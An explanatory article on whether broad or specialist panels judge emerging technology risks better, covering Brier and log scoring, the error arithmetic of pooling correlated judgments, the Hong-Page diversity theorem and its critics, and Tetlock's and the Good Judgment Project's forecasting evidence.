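# Does breadth of expertise on a panel improve judgments about emerging technology risks?

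## What a broad panel is and how its judgments are checked

Governments, laboratories and research funders convene panels to judge what harm might come from a new technology, such as a gene-editing tool, a nanomaterial or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A panel may produce a probability, a ranked list of concerns or an opinion on how severe the harm could be. These technologies are too new to have decades of accident records, so panels have to judge from partial knowledge. People disagree about who should do the judging. Some trust specialists who know the technology in depth, others want people from many fields, and a newer group prefers people with good forecasting records, whatever their training.

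Suppose an agency has ten seats to fill on a panel about a new gene-editing technique. Ten is a realistic size for a group that has to produce numerical estimates together. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) puts the current advice at four to ten people, because one eccentric answer can pull the average in a group of fewer than five, and an extra member adds very little beyond twelve. The agency could fill every seat with chemists and molecular biologists who have used the technique, choose one person from each of ten fields, including ecology and law, or hire ten good forecasters with no laboratory experience. It could also combine these approaches, but adding an ecologist would leave one fewer seat for molecular biologists.

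Official panels on AI tend to favour expertise from many fields. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI to have outstanding expertise in AI and related fields and an interdisciplinary perspective. It also requires a balance of regions and of men and women. The members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the European Union's equivalent panel at 60 members and also calls for multidisciplinary expertise. The Commission has filled all 60 seats, with specialities that range from cyber offence to the measurement of computing power. Neither the UN terms nor the EU regulation includes a record of accurate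 forecasts among its criteria.

### Three meanings of breadth

In the strict sense, a panel's breadth is the number of different fields or backgrounds its members come from, regardless of how much each member knows. A single person can also be broad. A generalist forecasts across many subjects without specialist training in them, and a superforecaster is a generalist with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Ten superforecasters who all work in software would be a narrow panel in the strict sense, though each is a broad forecaster. People also call a panel broad when it includes non-specialists, such as patients, residents near a test site or scientists from an unrelated discipline. These members are there because they stand outside the subject, whether or not anyone has tested how well they forecast.

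Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. If superforecasters beat virologists on questions about a pandemic, the agency learns something about forecasting skill but nothing about whether an economist would improve a panel of virologists. Likewise, a resident who spots a hazard that the engineers overlooked has not shown any skill at estimating its probability.

Bunderson and Sutcliffe (2002), in *Comparing Alternative Conceptualizations of Functional Diversity in Management Teams*, similarly distinguish the variety of specialists on a management team from the variety of experience each member has. They suggest that the effect of diversity may depend on which of the two a researcher measures. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose two experiments on forecasting catastrophes. One would compare teams chosen mainly for diverse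 viewpoints with teams chosen mainly for skill, and the other would compare teams chosen for their forecasting record with teams chosen for knowledge of the domain. They acknowledge that the contrast between diversity and talent is partly misleading, since good forecasters tend to argue with themselves from several points of view.

Depth is how much a member knows about the particular technology or harm under judgment, and a member can know the technology well without knowing the harm. A chemist who designs gene-editing tools knows how often they cut DNA in the wrong place and how hard they are to make. An epidemiologist knows how an altered virus might spread through a city and how quickly the hospitals would fill. Both are domain experts, people with professional knowledge of the field a question falls in, but each knows only part of what is needed to estimate the chance that an engineered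 organism kills 10,000 people within ten years.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes a hazard, which is a source of danger, from risk, which includes the likelihood that the source does actual damage, given the safeguards in place. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the Queen Elizabeth. A chemist knows a good deal about a chemical's hazards but may know little about the safeguards around it. So when a study reports that "specialists" did well or badly, it matters which kind the researchers recruited.

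### Three tasks

Kaplan and Garrick break risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They write risk as a set of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)},

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage if it happens. A panel may have to supply any of the three.

The most familiar task is estimating a defined risk. Somebody has already written down the scenario, and the panel puts a number on it.

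Noticing an unlisted risk is a different task from estimating the probability of a listed one. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents, said they worried about scenarios the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability, using as evidence that nothing in it had happened so far. This estimate doesn't identify any of the missing scenarios, so nobody can use it to design a safeguard against them. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that some people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If someone had asked him whether reaching in was risky, he would have said no, and more skill with probabilities would not have helped him.

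The third task is judging severity. Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because multiplying the two hides information that decision-makers need. A one-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths and the certainty of ten deaths both come to ten expected deaths, but few governments would treat them alike. Different kinds of damage, such as loss of life and loss of property, also have no common unit. Hanea and colleagues point out that assessing risk involves value judgments as well as facts. Two panellists who agree on every fact may therefore still rank the same harms differently.

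There is no reason to assume that the same ten people would be best at all three tasks.

### Four ways to run a panel

In a forecasting tournament, organisers publish questions with a deadline and an unambiguous test of what happened, and participants submit probabilities that the organisers later score. Some tournaments add debate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes one of these, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts first forecast alone, then debated in online groups of their own type. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again before submitting new forecasts. A design like this produces separate forecasts for specialists, generalists and mixed groups.

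A Delphi is a survey in rounds. Panellists answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) note that the panellists have no other contact with one another and that the field has no settled definition of consensus. For single values, researchers have used thresholds from 51% to 80% agreement. One variant does not seek consensus and instead averages the answers after a fixed number of rounds. Even when panellists agree at the end of a Delphi, they may be wrong.

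Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from experts and combining them. An expert might give a best estimate for an infection rate, with a low and a high value. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer privately, compare and discuss their answers with a facilitator, then answer privately again before an analyst combines the second set. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), by the protocol's developers, lists recruiting a diverse group as the first step. Cooke's classical method works without discussion of the answers. The analyst asks the experts test questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well, which is called performance weighting.

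A horizon scan collects, sorts and ranks little-known issues that may become important. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe the yearly scan in conservation. About 25 experts each submit two to five issues, and the group scores them anonymously for novelty, plausibility and potential impact. Each participant then investigates about five of the shortlisted issues. The organisers usually assign issues to people who are not experts in them, hoping for fewer preconceptions, and expect the experts to add their knowledge anyway. After a workshop, the group scores the issues again and publishes the top 15.

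### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N questions with forecasts fᵢ and outcomes oᵢ,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The example below compares two invented forecasters on three invented questions about the next twelve months.

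| Question | Outcome | Forecaster A | Squared error | Forecaster B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a regulator approve the technique for crops? | Yes (1) | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Will a laboratory report an accidental release? | No (0) | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Will the price of the main reagent halve? | No (0) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| **Brier score (mean)** | | | **0.215** | | **0.113** |

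Forecaster A came closer on two questions out of three but still has the worse score, because squaring the errors penalises a confident miss heavily. Forecasters can also expect a better score from reporting what they believe than from exaggerating their confidence. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 from saying so and a worse score of 0.30 from claiming certainty. Brier (1950) sought this property in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* because weather forecasters had been "hedging" to suit whatever scoring system their employers used. His original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2, so readers must halve its scores before comparing them with those on the 0-to-1 scale. A panel's combined forecast is scored in the same way, although averaging cannot remove an error that all the panellists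 share.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which events occur. When a calibrated forecaster says 80%, the event happens about 80% of the time. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain fell in only half of the cases where the forecast was 80% or higher, which shows clear overconfidence. But forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That constant forecast scores 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better, while the actual forecasts score 0.19.

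### Why harms are hard to score

Rain forecasts can be checked every day, but the harms that technology panels worry about are mostly rare. Suppose one panellist puts the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1% and another at 0.1%. This tenfold gap could decide whether a government regulates. Yet twenty years without an accident would have a probability of about 82% if the first panellist is right and 98% if the second is, so such a record would be weak evidence for either estimate. If an accident does happen in a given year, their Brier scores for that year are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score for such questions. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, here −4.6 for the first panellist and −6.9 for the second, and the penalty is unlimited for anyone who called the event impossible.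 This score separates the two panellists better after an accident, but there would still be few accidents to score. According to an article in Lawfare, forecasters of unprecedented events may not even have a past frequency to start from.

Many of the harms are also distant, so a forecast about 2050 can be checked only long after the decision it was meant to inform. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the field of forecasting when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people has no resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration.

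Prevention also makes forecasts hard to score. Suppose a panellist gives a 30% chance of a laboratory leak, the agency tightens its rules, and no leak occurs. The panellist scores 0.09 on that question, where lower is better, while a colleague who said 2% scores 0.0004. The 30% forecast looks worse, even though it may have been right and useful. Organisers can instead ask what would happen without new rules, but nobody can observe the answer once the rules are in place. The problem is worst for warnings that lead to effective prevention, which are the forecasts a government should most want.

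All of this assumes a well-formed question. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) stresses that tournament questions have to be more clear-cut than real situations usually are. Tournaments also cannot test judgments about a risk that nobody has listed.

### What researchers score instead

One substitute is to ask about events in the next year or two that would be warning signs of the larger harm. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such questions for AI risk, in which experts map how the answer to one question should change the probability of another. The near-term questions resolve quickly, but using them as a substitute assumes that skill in answering them carries over to judging the distant harm, which is usually untested.

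Test questions serve the same purpose in structured elicitation. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which experts answered ten questions about past rates of antibiotic resistance, for which the analysts had data, before projecting future rates. A good score is stronger evidence of good judgment when the test questions closely resemble the real ones. With a brand-new technology, there may be few past quantities to ask about.

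Karger and colleagues also propose reciprocal scoring, in which a team of accurate forecasters predicts the median answer of another such team. This provides feedback in days instead of decades, but the researchers concede that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

Researchers can check a horizon scan by going back to an old list and seeing what became of each item. Wintle and colleagues describe a review of the first conservation scan. The reviewers counted scientific and news articles on each topic before and after its listing, and had experts score how much the topic's importance had changed. Such a review catches false alarms more easily than omissions. Finding omissions would require listing the issues that became important but that the scanners never named, and Wintle and colleagues say this work is still needed.

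Substitutes for checking judgments against outcomes are weakest when the judgment is about severity. A survey can show whether toxicologists and chemists rate the same material differently, but if the feared accident never happens, no outcome will show which group judged its severity better. Even if the accident does happen, the death toll will not settle how much weight to give environmental damage, such as harm to a river.

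## The arithmetic of pooling deep and shallow judgments

The agency with ten seats to fill will have to combine ten estimates into one. Statisticians call this aggregation, and the simplest method is to take the mean. How much a panellist improves the mean depends on how large their errors usually are and whether the other panellists make the same ones.

### Why the mean beats the average panellist

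Suppose n panellists estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Call their estimates sᵢ and the mean of the estimates c. Each person's error splits into the distance from the panel's mean and the error of the mean itself:

sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ).

Now square both sides and average over the panel. The cross term disappears, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

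(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)².

The panel's squared error therefore equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their estimates. Suppose three panellists guess that laboratories will report 10, 16 and 28 accidents next year, and the true number is 15. Their squared errors are 25, 1 and 169, which average 65. The mean guess is 18, the spread around it is 56, and the panel's squared error is 65 − 56 = 9. The same identity holds for Brier scores, with θ equal to 0 or 1, so a panel that averages its probabilities never scores worse than its members do on average.

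A panel's pooled estimate can easily score worse than its best member's, as it did here, since one panellist said 16. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) covers more than ten thousand forecasting contests. The mean beat every participant in only 1.5% of them, and the median did so in 2.6%. An agency rarely knows in advance who the best forecaster will be, though if it did, it should just ask that person.

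Recruiting people who disagree can make a panel less accurate, even though the formula subtracts the spread of their judgments. In the accident example, if the third panellist had said 40 instead of 28, the spread would have tripled to 168, but the average individual error would have risen by even more, so the panel's squared error would have gone from 9 to 49. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticises Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, for overlooking this. Page said in a lecture that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small. As Romaniega acknowledges, Page has also written that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

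### Shared errors set a floor

The identity describes one set of estimates after the event. To choose a panel, the agency needs to know what error to expect. Write each panellist's error as b + uᵢ, where b is a bias that everyone shares and uᵢ averages zero over many questions. Let each uᵢ have variance v, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average of the uᵢ contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

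[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v[r + (1 − r)/n].

Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the panel's mean:

b² + v[r + (1 − r)/n].

Only the part of the error divided by n, the number of panelists, shrinks as the panel grows. If there is no bias and the errors are independent, the average of ten people's judgments has a tenth of the expected squared error of one person's. If the correlation between errors, r, is 0.6, the panel's expected squared error can never fall below 60% of one person's, even with a thousand members.

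Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, derive the same formula for unbiased forecasters. They also prove that it works when some pairs of panellists are more correlated than others. If v is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by v, the formula gives the average error over all possible panels of size n from the pool.

Diebold and colleagues then estimated r from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using forecasts from 1968 to 2023. The estimates were between 0.80 and 0.84 for economic growth and between 0.58 and 0.65 for inflation. At the shortest horizon, averaging five growth forecasts cut the expected squared error of a single forecaster by 16%, and averaging fifteen cut it by only 18.5%. For inflation, the cuts were 34% and 39%. Diebold and colleagues point out that economists' information overlaps heavily. The same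 is probably true of molecular biologists who read the same journals.

Economists can estimate r from decades of outcomes, but for a panel on a new technology r is largely a guess. Treating it as zero would make the panel look more reliable than it is. Yet Wilson (2017) notes in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* that most mathematical methods for combining expert judgments assume independence.

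### Ten specialists, ten generalists or five of each

Suppose the agency's panel has to estimate the yearly probability of a serious accident. The panellists work on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means being wrong by a factor of ten. All the numbers below are invented. The specialists know the technique well, so v = 1, but they have learned from the same papers, so r = 0.6. The generalists make larger errors, with v = 2, but they have less in common, so r = 0.2. For now, neither group has a shared bias.

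| Panel size | Specialists only | Generalists only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With three seats, the agency should prefer specialists. With six, the two groups are equally accurate, and with ten, the generalists are more accurate, even though each of them has twice the error variance of a specialist.

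A panel of five specialists and five generalists may do better than ten of either. Its mean is halfway between the means of the two groups, so its expected squared error is a quarter of the specialists' (0.68 for five people), plus a quarter of the generalists' (0.72), plus half the covariance between a specialist's error and a generalist's. If that covariance is 0.2, the total is 0.45, which is lower than for ten specialists or ten generalists. If it is 0.45, the total is 0.575, slightly worse than for ten generalists. The mixed panel and the ten generalists have the same expected error when the covariance is 0.42. A covariance that high could arise if the generalists took most of their information from the specialists' publications.

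*Optimal Forecasting Groups* (Lamberson and Page, 2012) gives the best mix of two such types for the general case. In small groups the more accurate type should be in the majority. In large groups the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance with one another should dominate. The invented panel follows this pattern when the covariance between the groups is 0.2. The best panel of three has two specialists and one generalist, while the best panel of ten has four specialists and six generalists. The exact split matters little, since that panel of ten has an expected squared error of 0.448 and a panel with five of each has 0.45. Replacing the first of ten specialists with a generalist matters much more, cutting the error from 0.64 to 0.58.

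Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming two distinct types. In their model, the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgments differ most from everyone else's, and negatively correlated judgments are even better than independent ones. They compare this to hedging an investment with an asset that does well when the others do badly. The newcomer's skill still matters. For large groups, according to *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, diversity trades off linearly against accuracy.

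None of this establishes that broad panels are better. The formula depends on how panelists' errors correlate, and covering more fields may not make those errors less correlated. Ten generalists who all follow the same news could easily have r = 0.5, which would make their expected squared error 1.10 instead of 0.56. An economist and a lawyer who both defer to the same biologist would add little independent information to a panel, even though they come from different fields.

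### When one group is biased

A shared bias can reverse the ranking. Suppose the generalists have read a lot of alarming coverage and tend to overestimate the risk by a factor of about three, a bias of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. Or suppose the specialists hope to use the technique and tend to underestimate the risk by the same factor. The table gives the expected squared error of each ten-person panel, with a covariance of 0.2 between the groups.

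| Panel | No bias | Only generalists biased | Only specialists biased | Both biased in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Ten generalists | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Five of each | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

When only one group is biased, the mixed panel's error rises less, because averaging in the other five members halves the bias and so cuts its contribution to the squared error to a quarter. If the groups err by the same amount in opposite directions, the biases cancel and the error returns to 0.45. But if the generalists overestimated the risk tenfold, the mixed panel's error would be 0.70, and the agency would have done better with ten specialists.

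Averaging people's judgments can be worthwhile even when those people are biased. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on sports betting in which the information given to participants increased their bias. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it still did better than individuals drawn from it.

### Small panels chosen for accuracy

The agency could also rank the candidates by likely accuracy and average only the best few. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The wisdom of select crowds*, studied this compromise between following one expert and averaging everybody. An earlier draft, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), describes four studies of well-chosen groups of three to six experts. Choosing a single expert is risky because the average opinion is often more accurate than the person the group considers most knowledgeable. A small group keeps some of the protection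 of averaging but leaves out the weakest judges. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, suggests that such a group may work better than the whole crowd in certain settings.

The error formula shows when averaging only the best-ranked people beats averaging everyone. Suppose a pool of twenty people has an average error variance of 2 and a correlation between errors of r = 0.3. Averaging all twenty gives an expected squared error of 0.67. If the best five have a variance of 1.2 and the same correlation, averaging only those five gives 0.53. If the ranking is worthless, choosing the top five is the same as choosing five people at random, and the error is 0.88. The ranking might also be sound but favour people who think alike. If the best five have r = 0.6, their error is 0.82, which is also worse than averaging everyone.

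Selecting the top performers helps when past performance predicts future performance and those performers do not all share one approach. A good forecasting record can be evidence of the first condition. Checking the second requires comparing the candidates' errors with one another, not just ranking their individual scores. An analyst can also keep everyone and weight their judgments by past performance, but correlated errors are a problem for that method too.

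### Noticing an issue takes only one person

If one panellist out of ten spots a risk that nobody has listed and tells the others, the panel has found it. The nine who missed it do no harm, so averaging is the wrong model for finding such risks.

Suppose an unlisted issue is equally likely to belong to any of ten fields. A panellist from the right field notices it with probability 0.3 and anyone else with probability 0.02, and they notice independently. Ten members of a single field have one chance in ten of coming from the right one. If they do, at least one of them notices the issue with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If they don't, the probability is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Overall,

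0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.18 ≈ 0.26.

With one member from each field, exactly one panellist always comes from the right field, and the probability is

1 − 0.7 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.42.

The broad panel finds the issue 42% of the time and the narrow panel 26%. A panel with two members from each of five fields would find it 38% of the time, so the agency could give up some breadth and lose only four percentage points. The broad panel would lose its lead only if its experts were much less capable, with about a 12% chance of noticing an issue in their own field instead of 30%.

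The result depends heavily on the agency not knowing which field the issue belongs to. If it has good reason to think the chance of molecular biology is more than about 30%, ten molecular biologists are the better choice. The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes the panel keeps whatever one member finds. A panel that ranks issues by vote may discard an issue that only one person understands.

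### Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for diverse groups also concerns search. *Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) attributes the benefits of diversity in problem solving to "superadditivity", in which people's tools achieve more together than separately. Page contrasts this with the portfolio effects that make averaging work.

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model people searching a set of possible solutions for the best one, such as the most efficient engine design. Each person starts from some solution and improves it until they can't improve it further. In a group, the next person takes over from there, and the search ends only at a solution that nobody in the group can improve.

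Hong and Page simulated this with 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A "problem solver" is a list of three different step lengths, each between 1 and 12. With the list 1, 4, 11, the solver checks the point one step ahead, then four steps, then eleven, and moves whenever the new value is higher. It stops when none of the three steps helps. They ranked all the possible solvers by their average result and compared the ten best with ten random ones. In a typical run, the best ten averaged 87.1 when working alone and the random ten averaged 85.6. But when the solvers worked together, the random groups did better, averaging 94.53 over 50 trials against 92.56 for the best. The best solvers had similar lists and tended to get stuck in the same places. With groups of twenty, the averages were closer, at 94.72 for the random groups and 93.78 for the best, because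 the larger group of top performers was more varied.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on these assumptions:

- Everyone values the solutions in the same way, and exactly one solution is the best.
- Nobody ever makes a solution worse, and searching again from one's own stopping point achieves nothing.
- No individual finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one person in the pool would move away from it.
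- One person performs better on average than everyone else.

An organiser draws people at random from this pool, and the same person can be drawn more than once. The theorem states that, with probability one, there are two numbers N₁ < N such that N₁ randomly drawn people do better together than the N₁ best individual performers among N drawn people. The proof makes the random group large enough to include, for each sticking point, someone who can improve on it, so the group always reaches the best solution. It then makes N so much larger that the top N₁ are all copies of the best performer. These copies all get stuck in the same places, so their group sometimes fails to reach the best solution.

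### Thompson's objection and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) criticizes both the theorem and the simulation. She shows that the theorem is false as originally stated. If two mediocre solutions are equally good, the problem solvers may switch between them indefinitely and never reach the best one. Ruling out ties repairs the proof, but Thompson argues that the repaired theorem is trivial because its assumptions already guarantee that the whole pool succeeds and that the best individual sometimes fails.

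Thompson illustrates the role of the copies with six problem solvers, chosen by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly select all six. Among 10,000 throws, the best fifty selections will almost certainly all be copies of the top solver. The theorem compares these two groups of fifty, but employers cannot choose among thousands of copies of six applicants. Real people painting a house would also divide up the work, whereas ten copies of one algorithm would all paint the same wall.

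The simulation does not meet the theorem's assumptions, so it needs separate criticism. Thompson reproduced its result but attributed the random group's success to randomness, which often improves algorithms. To test this, Thompson built groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity. These groups all did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

The result of that test may depend more on the measure than on diversity. The measure compares two lists position by position, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. When step lengths run from 1 to 20, a group of ten can get the highest possible score with only ten different lengths, while ten random solvers use about sixteen on average. Singer defended the diversity interpretation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), one of two replies to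 Thompson that Romaniega describes as unanswered.

The other is by Kuehn (2017), who dismissed ties as a minor problem that a simple tie-breaking rule would fix. Romaniega answers that such a rule only chooses between the two mediocre solutions and still never leads to the best one. In his own reply, printed with The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited 'diversity trumps ability' study*, Page concedes that he and Hong left out the assumption of no ties, but points out that ties have probability zero when the values are random. He also says that the conditions have to be strong because the theorem requires the random group always to win, and that one can construct conditions under which either diversity or ability wins.

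Romaniega constructs a version of the theorem that favours ability. Members can disagree, and the search stops if one person undoes another's change. Nobody in the able group ever makes a solution worse, but one member of the diverse group does so for one solution. The able group then always reaches the best solution, and the diverse group sometimes fails to. This theorem depends on its assumptions as much as the original does, so the agency can't use either one to decide which group to hire.

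The simulation's result also depends on its landscape. On Hong and Page's circle, the value of one point can't be used to predict the value of the next, so an expert has little to learn. If neighbouring points have similar values, groups of the best performers do better, although a larger pool of search methods favours diverse groups again. Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and Democracy*, object to using the model to argue against government by experts, partly because of what its "best-performing agents" represent. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

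For a panel on technology risk, the most demanding assumption is that members recognise a better answer when someone offers one. Engineers can test a proposed engine, but a panellist who hears that the yearly chance of an accident is 0.3% instead of 1% has no comparable test, so the group may abandon a good estimate for a bad one. An unlisted hazard is harder to check than an engine but easier than a probability. If a toxicologist points out that a reagent is poisonous, the other panellists will probably see the danger at once, but they may dismiss a subtler warning because they lack the training to understand it.

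## Geopolitics and COVID-19: generalist forecasters against specialists

The formulas for pooling judgments don't show how accurate real specialists and generalists are. The longest records of their accuracy come from politics, and these records are the main source of the claim that generalists beat experts.

### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected Cold War analysts disagreed about where the conflict was heading. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock began collecting checkable forecasts from experts and waited to see which came true. The project lasted about 20 years, and Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

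The 284 participants came from politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. They averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialities. A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that they gave 82,361 probability estimates. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock scored the answers both as probabilities and as right or wrong guesses.

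Tetlock concluded that most experts did little better than chance, which here means giving each of three outcomes a probability of one third. They also did no better than "dilettantes", Tetlock's name for experts answering questions outside their speciality. An expert on Japan could forecast Russian politics about as well as an expert on Russia. According to CXO Advisory's summary of the book, people who forecast well in their own field also forecast well outside it. Participants in general overestimated the chance of change, specialists more so than dilettantes.

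Knowledge still had some value. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says that experts were bad at forecasting but others were worse, and that simple algorithms beat them all. But the extra depth that separates a Russia specialist from another well-informed student of politics did not improve the forecasts.

Political leaning and optimism made no consistent difference to accuracy either. Long Now (2007) reports that the only consistent pattern was in how people thought. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and were readier to doubt themselves, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explained events with one big idea. But a fox can be a specialist, since someone who has studied a single country for thirty years may still weigh several theories about it. The finding is a reason to look for open-minded panellists, but it doesn't show how many fields a panel should cover.

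### The Good Judgment Project and the intelligence analysts

Amateurs with proven forecasting records, who were not part of Tetlock's first study, emerged from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded from 2010 to 2015. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it. The project trained forecasters to use base rates (how often similar events happened in the past), put them into teams, and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with the best records. Each year it named the top 2% of participants superforecasters and had them work together. Their accuracy improved instead of falling back towards the average, which suggests that they had not just been lucky.

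The project became famous for a claim, leaked to The Washington Post, that its best amateurs had beaten intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified information. The analysts had made their forecasts in a prediction market on a classified network, where they traded options for points. If an option paying one point when an event happened traded at 0.60, the market's forecast was 60%. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts there.

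Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, examined the claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and in an article for the think tank IFP, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). They traced it to an unpublished study by Goldstein and colleagues. That study did find a difference of 35%, but only when it used the most accurate of about twenty ways of combining the amateurs' forecasts. The size of the advantage depended on the method:

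| How the amateurs' forecasts were combined | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Best weighted method | About 35% better |
| Prediction market, like the analysts' | About 10% better, not statistically significant |
| Simple average | Notably worse |

The best method weighted people by their past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, then moved the result closer to 0 or 1. This last step, called extremizing, was not applied to the analysts' market, and it can improve a score without any new information. Suppose the weighted average is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3 (2.33). Squaring the odds gives 5.44, a probability of 84%. The Brier score then improves from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens and worsens from 0.49 to 0.71 if it doesn't. Extremizing helps when each forecaster has a different piece of the evidence, because their average is then too cautious.

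The study did not test superforecasters on their own either. Oliver, a reader of the 2022 review, pointed out that the amateur pool combined thousands of ordinary forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, confirmed this, and Leech and Yagudin corrected their review. Another reader questioned whether the analysts counted as experts, since a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

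Intelligence analysts usually write reports rather than trade in prediction markets. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, asked readers to turn the wording of 41 intelligence reports into probabilities. The analysts' prediction market was more accurate than the reports. However, the readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and readers who were better forecasters got better scores from the same reports. The reports' scores may therefore reflect the readers' forecasting skill as much as the analysts'.

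Other evidence is more favorable to specialists. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts from real intelligence reports. In the 2,013 that used codable phrases such as "likely", the analysts were very well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident, whereas Tetlock's experts had been overconfident. One reason may be that analysts have to answer for their mistakes at work.

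### How large is the generalists' advantage?

Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compared skilled generalists with experts, and only one that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. On its 217 questions about infectious disease, the experienced forecasters did about 3% better than the experts. People who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best. The experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so the forecasters' lead over ordinary experts might be larger.

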